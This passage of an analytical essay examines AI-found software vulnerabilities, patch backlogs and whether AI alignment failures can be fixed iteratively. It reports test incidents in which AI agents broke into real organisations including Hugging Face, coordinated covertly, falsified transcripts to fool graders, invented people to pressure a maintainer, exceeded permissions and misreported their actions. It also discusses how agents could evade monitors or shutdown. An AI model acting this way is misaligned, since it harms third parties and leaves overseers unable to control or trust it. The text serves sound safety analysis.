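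The curl reports allow a rough correction to the November backlog. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, and the other 3,225 had gone to maintainers unchecked. If every checked report described a vulnerability, and the unchecked ones did so as rarely as curl's, maintainers would have received about 2,200 vulnerabilities and would still have about 1,600 to patch. This is only a guess, because people have examined curl more thoroughly than most programs and its maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. The reports that don't describe vulnerabilities still take time to read, and most of the faults in them may be worth fixing.

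Stenberg says the invented flaws that AI users used to send him had practically disappeared by spring 2026, and that he now has a harder problem, a large volume of mostly accurate reports. Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly seventy.

curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. They fixed 22 in a single October release, which they had brought forward because one was "rather significant", according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026). So the low severity of the November findings might not mean that curl is running out of serious flaws. Preventing whole classes of flaw, as elspood hopes to do, might not help curl much either, since Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of the 81.

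Curl's maintainers had too much work, so they decided to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from 26 October, after years of private disclosure. Anyone can now help assess and fix these flaws, but attackers can also read about them before users have a corrected version. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time, because he saw no way to avoid it.

### Three hours and 243 days

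Healey writes that five years ago, ten months passed between the publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it. He says the gap is now three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. He doesn't say how these figures were measured, and other figures are quite different. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson, an executive at the software company Red Hat, estimates that the largest American companies take over 40 days to patch a critical flaw. He also says that attackers now start exploiting flaws seven days before anyone else knows about them.

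The patching figures may differ because large companies fix critical flaws sooner than ordinary organisations fix the average flaw. The three-hour figure for the delay between publication and attack covers only flaws that somebody attacks, so it doesn't show how many flaws are attacked. When attackers start before a flaw is published, installing patches faster can limit the damage but can't prevent the first attacks.

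Even with these reservations, attackers can strike much sooner than they could in 2003. Organisations that take 243 days to patch would have been open to Slammer, which came six months after its patch, but now they may face an attack on the day a patch is released. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview, starting from flaws that were already public, wrote eight different exploits within hours for well under $20,000.

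Yet the wave of attacks these figures seem to imply had not come by mid-2026. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, in which the number of published flaws had risen sharply but the number that attackers exploited was not growing year over year. He took this as a sign of hype. In November he still thought attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws that Glasswing had made public.

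This is some of the better evidence for the optimists. Flaws were never scarce, and Odlyzko had already noticed that attackers ignored many of them. If attackers lack accomplices, time or a way to make money, more flaws won't change much. However, VulnCheck can count only attacks that someone has noticed, and a few months may be too short for criminals to learn new methods. Much also depends on attackers remaining people with those limits.

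### A model of the backlog

Suppose, for illustration, that a body of software contains 10,000 hidden flaws and programmers add 1,000 a year. If people find 10 percent of the hidden flaws each year, they find 1,000, as many as programmers add. The number of hidden flaws stays the same, and a team that can patch 2,000 a year needs only half its capacity to fix the ones found.

Now suppose that AI raises the rate of discovery to 100 percent a year. This means that a flaw stays hidden for one year on average instead of ten. (Discovery happens continuously, so in the first year people find about 63 percent of the original flaws rather than all of them.) After *t* years, the number of hidden flaws is

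1,000 + 9,000e⁻ᵗ

which falls quickly towards 1,000. If the team can still patch only 2,000 a year, the backlog of flaws that people have found but not patched is

9,000(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − 1,000*t*

It peaks at about 5,800 after 2.2 years and takes about nine years to clear.

The two expressions add up to 10,000 − 1,000*t*, the total number of unpatched flaws, hidden or known. As long as there is a backlog, the total falls by 1,000 a year, because the team patches 2,000 flaws and programmers add 1,000. Faster discovery would not speed this up. At the peak of the backlog, 7,800 flaws are still open, only 22 percent fewer than at the start. Defenders know about three-quarters of them, but anyone else with a similar tool might too.

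Raising the capacity to patch makes a large difference:

| Patches a year | Largest backlog | Time until the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rises towards 9,000 | Never |
| 1,500 | 7,100 | 18 years |
| 2,000 | 5,800 | 9 years |
| 4,000 | 2,700 | 2.8 years |
| 10,000 | None | No backlog forms |

Doubling the team's capacity from 2,000 to 4,000 fixes a year cuts the wait by more than two-thirds, because the team then fixes 3,000 more flaws a year than arrive, up from 1,000. Some organisations are trying to add capacity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a $5 billion programme by IBM and Red Hat, with 20,000 engineers, that had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws since June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and promised to shift the company's support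 gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

How long patching takes to catch up depends on how many flaws exist, which is disputed, and how many new ones programmers add. With 100,000 hidden flaws instead of 10,000, and the same 2,000 patches a year, the backlog would take 99 years to clear. If programmers use AI to check code before release and add only 200 flaws a year, the original backlog of 10,000 clears in about five and a half years. If they use AI to write careless code faster and add more than 2,000 flaws a year, the backlog never clears. In April, Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that programs people generate with AI are generally full of flaws. He expected AI to improve, but treated the eventual quality of its code as an open question.

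The model is too pessimistic in treating all flaws alike. Suppose that one flaw in ten is serious and the team always patches serious flaws first. People then find at most about 1,000 serious flaws a year, well within the team's capacity, so none has to wait. A society could muddle through this way, with thousands of known flaws but little harm. But someone has to identify the serious flaws, and that work has overloaded curl's maintainers. Stenberg says that AI systems are still bad at telling a vulnerability from a bug and at judging severity, but that human reporters are too.

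The model also overstates defenders' progress, because it counts a flaw as gone once somebody has written a patch. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them. Most victims of the Slammer worm had a patch available, and some devices will never get one.

### What will not be patched

In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan sort systems by how easily people can confirm a flaw and repair it. Phones, web browsers and large internet services are easy to update, so AI should eventually make them safer. Flaws in household appliances and industrial equipment may be easy to find and confirm, but owners rarely update these devices and sometimes can't. In large systems made of thousands of interacting services, engineers may struggle to tell whether a suspected flaw is real.

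Their old-fashioned advice for machines that nobody can patch is to put them behind a restrictive firewall that someone does keep up to date, and to give each part of a connected system only the access it needs. Other safeguards then have to make up for the unpatched flaws, much as Odlyzko described. This is cheaper than replacing every power transformer and heating controller, but owners have to know what they have connected.

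Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to come out ahead "eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant attacks. Healey expects a similar sequence but is gloomier about the interval, which he calls "years of hell". He cites Rob Joyce, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, who compared the coming losses to a forest fire that clears out old software, after which something healthier may grow. Until then, Healey thinks, AI-run defences will mainly protect the richest and best-organised defenders, and customers who rely on the big AI companies and platforms for protection.

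If a few companies defend most of the world's networks, many defences could fail for the same reason. Organisations that patch independently, even badly, don't all stop patching at once. Healey's example of the risk is a short-lived US government order that shut down access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He also expects most countries to depend on American or Chinese companies for protection, and to resent it.

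These forecasts fit the iterative view only if society can bear the losses in the meantime. Neither Healey nor Schneier estimates those losses, and both focus mainly on people who use AI as a tool. Someone who accepts the single-shot premise would worry that a misaligned agent might arrive during those years, while the backlog of flaws was still large, and that defenders would then have no chance to catch up.

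Schneier thinks the same abilities will turn up flaws in other systems of rules. An AI that can search a program for mistakes can probably search a tax code for loopholes, and he is confident that investment banks are already trying this. A company can patch its software in days, but a legislature usually takes years to change a tax law, and the people who profit from the loophole can lobby to keep it open.

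## Whether what held back human attackers would hold back an AI agent

An unpatched flaw does harm only when somebody exploits it, and people have left most flaws alone. Odlyzko's reasons mostly concern the attackers, who leave traces, depend on accomplices and have limited resources. A misaligned agent might share some of those limits and escape others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests without being told to. Those incidents give some evidence about which limits still apply to AI agents.

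### The price of a dog's name

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although nearly all of them have a weak point in their defences and security advice often assumes that one weak point is enough for an attacker. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that this is because a criminal who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average, so the takings from successful attacks must cover the cost of the failed ones. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

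If an attempt costs *c*, works with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it works, the attack is profitable on average only when *pG* is greater than *c*. Suppose a thief needs 15 minutes to find each name and values his time at $20 an hour. One name in a thousand opens an account, and he can take $500 from each. An attempt then costs him $5 and brings in 50 cents on average, so he would spend $5 million worth of time on a million people to steal $500,000. The thousand people whose accounts he could open are safe because he can't tell them from the other 999,000 without paying for the whole search.

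Now suppose that an AI tool finds each name for ten cents. The same attack costs $100,000 and makes a $400,000 profit. A thousand accounts have lost their protection without anyone discovering a new flaw. Cheap AI could similarly let ordinary criminals use many weaknesses they have always ignored.

A misaligned agent is a different case, because *G* need not be money and someone else may be paying *c*. If it keeps trying for as long as it has computing power, whatever the odds, the need for profit does not restrain it.

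### An attack with nothing to gain

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specific vulnerability to get a secret string, called a flag, out of a program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks are impossible because the intended vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

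According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. They left one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. On 4 July their traffic knocked this service out. OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The team had made the same mistake as elspood's client, who blocked last year's attack without fixing the cause.

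Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

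Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a grader would also check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the calculated flags.

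On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning an agent extracted files from the company's servers through a previously unknown flaw, and by the afternoon another could run commands there. By 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines. At about 01:30 that morning, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

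OpenAI still did not know that it was responsible. From 13 to 19 July its agents turned to the company's own network, and they had gained administrator access to a research cluster by the time staff began stopping the tests. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's technical report describes several missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the people leading the July response did not know how significant this was.

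### Tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

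In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and it carried on after eventually recognising that the company was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security system removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that its victim was real. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

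AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

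| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents were after | Clues to how a test was graded | The flag in a hacking exercise | The solution to a hacking exercise |
| Scale | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs, 3 organisations | 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions |
| Time before the testers understood | Nearly ten weeks from the first unauthorised message | At least twelve weeks from the earliest incident | About three days |
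| What gave it away | An alert about unusual use of credentials | A search of old records | An alert about data leaving through an anonymity network |

People regained control in all three cases, and as far as the reports show, the models only ran where their developers or testers could switch them off. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

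None of these incidents shows an agent with a long-term plan. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent in his company's systems "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about what an agent that wanted power would do, but much better evidence about whether the usual restraints work on an attacker that isn't motivated by money.

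### Which restraints held

The need for *profit* did not restrain the OpenAI agents, who spent an enormous amount of computation on an attack that could not make money. A criminal gang would have sold what it found or given up. The agents' narrow aim limited the damage, because most of what Hugging Face stored was of no use to them. A narrow aim is a less reliable limit than the need for profit, because an agent with a broader aim would have had more reasons to take things.

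*Fear of being traced* did not stop the agents either, although they thought a great deal about their records. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had were clearly interested in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7 percent falsified an entry somewhere, apparently as small experiments. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people. Prison is no threat to an agent, and the end of its run matters less to it than it would to a person. Some agents with little computing budget left even agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

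Traces were still useful afterwards. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, far more than the police usually have on a gang. But the transcripts were so long that the three people reading them needed some $400,000 worth of help from AI models, which made errors. Traces can also be useful during an attack. OpenAI has a system that reads its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the version it had deployed by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim for the safeguards on its public products. Both are the company's judgements in hindsight, but they support Barak's view that the alarm matters more than the lock. An alert would bring people in to respond, whether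 or not it deterred the agent.

The agents had no trouble finding accomplices. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. They specialised, gave one another assignments and passed on unfinished work. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A human gang has to recruit people who can keep a secret and trust them with a share of the money, whereas nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, working on different tasks.

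Odlyzko's point that a larger gang is more likely to do something stupid holds up rather well, though. The agents' own traffic caused the 4 July outage, which brought in the security team. Some agents ignored other agents' requests to pause and blocked their work. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So even agents that are copies of each other don't always agree. But none of this stopped the attack, and much of the protection would disappear with a model whose copies cooperated more reliably.

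Agents may not even need to run at the same time to benefit from each other's work. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes something similar in its own tests, where one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress of a different, earlier model. RAND concludes that an incident nobody has fully cleaned up may give the next attacker a head start.

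*Time and money* still limit an agent, but less than they limit people. AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder puts the price of one long AI attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with a model called GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each price is for an attempt that may fail, and Opus 4.6 got only halfway on average. If a model that finished three attempts in ten cost five times as much as Opus, or $425 an attempt, a completed attack would cost about $1,400. A person charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000. The saving per attack is modest on these assumptions. The larger difference is that an attacker can pay for a thousand attempts at once without finding a thousand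 experts.

Money can also be hard for an agent to get. To publish its package, Mythos 5 tried to get an email address, and a phone number to register for it, but the phone number cost money. Its several attempts to get the money all failed. Here the ties to the physical world that Odlyzko described did hold the agent back, until it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

Hugging Face had obstacles of this kind too. Even after an agent found the exposed credentials on 10 July, others spent the rest of that day asking for access to private datasets and trying to open accounts. A few got approval, but others heard nothing or were turned away as bots, and OpenAI has found no account that its agents managed to create. The obstacles stopped mattering early the next morning, when an agent found the flaw in the servers that let the others get around them and download private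 datasets without approval.

*Slowness* therefore still partly restrains AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face took about 19 hours to get from the first working credentials to the first stolen files, and most of another day to reach several groups of machines. This is quick for an intrusion that depended on finding new flaws, but far slower than the Slammer worm, which spread in ten minutes. People can respond within a day if they are alerted. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Such a rule would have helped against the July agents, but it would be too slow to stop a worm as fast as Slammer.

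Finally, an attacker who relies on the internet has a reason not to wreck it. The July agents weren't careful about this, since their traffic brought down the service they were using to talk. An agent that planned further ahead would probably be more careful, because it would need electricity, data centres and networks until it could replace them. That makes a deliberate collapse of the internet less likely, but it also gives such an agent a motive to stay quiet, and a quiet intruder is harder to find than one that causes an outage. Moore and colleagues worried about this in 2003, when they imagined a worm that spread and then lay dormant.

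### A network with nobody defending it

Simulated attacks are the most careful measurements of what agents can do, but they leave out much of what an attacker would face. In AISI's spring tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to take over all of The Last Ones, a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and its results were still improving at the largest computing budget AISI allowed. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that represents industrial equipment. In a later round, a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones and three of ten at Cooling Tower.

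In AISI's tests, the agent starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. RAND also wants tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but notes that these are much more complex and expensive to run.

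The Hugging Face intrusion provides some evidence because the target was a working company with its own security and staff. The agents found new flaws and got far into its systems. They lost access once the staff acted, but nearly all of the leading agents had already stopped for another reason, so nobody knows how they would have responded to a determined defence.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points the other way. Irregular, which also provided Anthropic's faulty test environment, found that OpenAI's newest model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that holds up, agents are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, which is good news for defenders who monitor their systems, though many organisations don't.

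### Switching it off

An optimist can reply that an AI agent, unlike Slammer, can't run on just any server it breaks into, because a leading AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware. In July the agents could run commands on other companies' machines, but the model that produced those commands stayed on OpenAI's, so the agents stopped when the runs ended. OpenAI then cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers. On this argument, missing many warnings is tolerable as long as developers can still shut the model down.

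The July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which makes this less comforting. Nothing in the reports suggests that they used it to copy the model. But with that access, an agent that wanted to keep running would have been much better placed to do so than one confined to its test.

The reply is also weaker for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall those copies, and any cloud customer can rent hardware to run them. TechInformed reports that one such model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average in tests, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder, citing AISI's figures, reports that open models trail the best closed ones by about seven months in this test. AISI cautions that its measurements of the gap do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If open models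 do match them, stopping a dangerous agent will mean finding whoever is hosting it and persuading them to shut it down.

Defenders have the same models, which is why Barak is optimistic. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to find and fix several real mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. The METR and Redwood investigators could not have read the July transcripts in time without GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol was also one of the attackers' models, and the investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators saw no case of Sol lying, but could not rule it out. Defenders who use AI to monitor AI need some reason to trust the monitor, a problem the people who cleaned up after Slammer did not have.

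Current agents also make many mistakes. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided it wasn't, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems as proof that they were staged. AISI's agent drew attention to itself by using an anonymity network. Optimists can fairly say that such mistakes give people time to learn, and Anthropic noticed that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped. Anthropic is cautious about calling this a trend, because it has only three models, each in a different situation. A model with better judgement might stop more often when it should, but if its aims were bad, it would also make fewer of the mistakes that exposed the July agents.

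If all this failed, people could try disconnecting networks. This works on a small scale, and it ended the incidents. AISI isolated its machines. Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's system they had been using as a base. Disconnecting also worked for Healey's bank in 2003 and for companies that NotPetya had not yet reached. Each of these organisations knew which machines to cut off and had the authority to do it.

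A whole country, or the world, has no such switch. Clark's design goals gave top priority to communication during failures and ruled out any single body in charge, so the internet's resilience would make it harder to shut down. A shutdown would also cut off banks, hospitals and the engineers trying to coordinate a response, and few organisations could now manage a week offline as Healey's bank did. It would be justified only if it did less harm than the agent, which would be hard to judge early, when a shutdown would be most useful.

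Disconnection also wouldn't remove an agent. A copy in a data centre with its own power would keep running, though cut off from its other copies. The bank's week offline worked because its staff knew which flaw to patch and patched it in that time. People who disconnected without knowing where the agent was, or what it had left behind, would face the same agent when they reconnected. Slammer, which wasn't designed to resist removal, was still circulating seven years after its outbreak.

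## Whether AI failures can be noticed and repaired as software flaws are

Shutting down a misbehaving AI system gives people time to repair it, just as a week offline gave Healey's bank time to install Microsoft's patch. But Microsoft's engineers knew which functions didn't check the length of their input, and the patch added that check. Nobody can find the corresponding line in a language model, because the model isn't made of lines that someone wrote.

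### Patching code and correcting a model

Training automatically adjusts a model's weights, at first so that it predicts text better. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by showing it examples of good answers or by scoring its answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To correct a fault, they usually fine-tune the model further with examples aimed at that fault.

This makes most steps of a repair harder than they were with SQL Server. Anyone who understood that flaw could trigger it at will, but Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in only six of 141,006 test runs, and repeating those runs might not reproduce the behaviour. A patch changes a few instructions and leaves the rest of the program alone, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for many other things, so correcting one fault can create another. No version number can confirm the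 repair, so a developer can only test the model in a sample of situations and hope that it behaves the same way in the rest.

Researchers may be able to find the cause of an AI failure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how they would search for it by reading training logs, testing copies of the model from different stages of training, and using tools that trace a behaviour back to particular training data. In easy cases they might find a badly designed reward or a batch of wrongly labelled examples. When tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of *reward hacking* (getting credit for a task without really doing it), Anthropic partly corrected the problem by adjusting its fine-tuning.

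Models are easier to repair in one important way. The leading developers run their models on computers they control, so they can replace a faulty version for every customer at once. Nine in ten SQL Servers still lacked the patch after six months, which probably would not have happened if Microsoft had run them all. A developer can also return to a copy it saved before training went wrong. Neither advantage applies to the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded.

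### Ten failures with known tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that developers can correct models quickly. AI agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model and tried them out for up to 48 hours. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

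The agents' score came from *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

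For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that an automated auditor held with the models.

When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over. elspood's client had the same problem with its web forms because it defended them only against the attacks in the latest test. Training on several versions of a problem seems to have made improvements carry over, which supports the iterative view as long as people have already seen the failure in several forms.

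These repairs also reduce a failure without removing it. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Even a much larger reduction might not be enough if the failure is dangerous. At the rate Anthropic found in its hacking tests, ten million runs would include about 425 break-ins at real organisations, and training that prevented 90 percent of them would leave about 43.

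Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the price of trying many corrections than of who has better ideas. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour each, and the researchers $150.

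In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of work, using some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The scores are close, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit used for scoring.

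Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or too rare to have a test. They also did not check whether the corrections would survive long training on other tasks. In software, a patched length check keeps working when programmers add an unrelated feature, unless they break it by mistake.

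In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues worry that when alignment research has no reliable test, AI agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then fail to align the next model while believing they had succeeded. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage anything.

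Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. They caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

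### GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had a new failure to correct, so it paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its systems and, it says, strengthened its alignment training. It also began requiring its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

One of OpenAI's new tests gave a model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether it exceeded its permissions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its new model, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

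AISI's own simulations produced a very different result, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim will install. Astra carried out such an attack without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

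Some of this increase may reflect skill, since the figures count completed attacks and Astra is a better hacker than Sol. AISI also ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have realised that the targets were not real. But Astra sometimes kept attacking even though its instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had expressly forbidden it. OpenAI's correction seems to have worked in the situation it was meant for, but much less well in a similar one.

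OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two of OpenAI's own safety evaluations. It carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

 

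In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain also says that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, which customers want, but the same persistence may have made it more likely to overstep. Microsoft faced no such trade-off, because customers gained nothing from the missing length check.

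OpenAI had not yet found the cause of the decline when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. Safeguards can restrain a model without removing the tendency that made them necessary.

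As an example of muddling through, this went fairly well. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public got the model, and the company accepted a delay while racing Anthropic. But the model had become worse at staying within its permissions only weeks after OpenAI announced a perfect score on a test of that ability.

### Whether training has an enemy

Critics of Yudkowsky's comparison object that training isn't an adversary. Attackers will study a security product that stops 99 percent of new attacks and soon get past it most of the time. The mathematics of training doesn't adapt to what developers do, so a method that produces a well-behaved model 99 times out of 100 will go on doing so. Treating a model as an adversary might also backfire, just as parents who treated their children as burglars would probably raise them badly. On this argument, decades of insecure software are a poor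 guide to how hard alignment will be.

The usual reply is that the hundredth model would be an enemy, because a misaligned model could look for ways around its makers' precautions. The critics accept this, but they expect training to produce such models rarely and think developers should concentrate on not creating one. The two sides therefore disagree about how often training goes wrong and whether tests would reveal it.

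Suppose that a share *m* of training attempts produce a misaligned model, that tests catch a share *d* of those, and that tests never reject a good model. A developer retrains until a model passes. The chance that the model it ends up with is misaligned is

*m*(1 − *d*) / (*m*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *m*)

| Attempts that go wrong | Chance of a misaligned model if tests catch 90% | If tests catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
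| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 47% | 8% |

If the critics are right that training seldom goes wrong, even mediocre tests are enough. If training usually goes wrong, a model that passes good tests can still be quite likely to be dangerous. A developer that has had to retrain many times should suspect that its training usually goes wrong.

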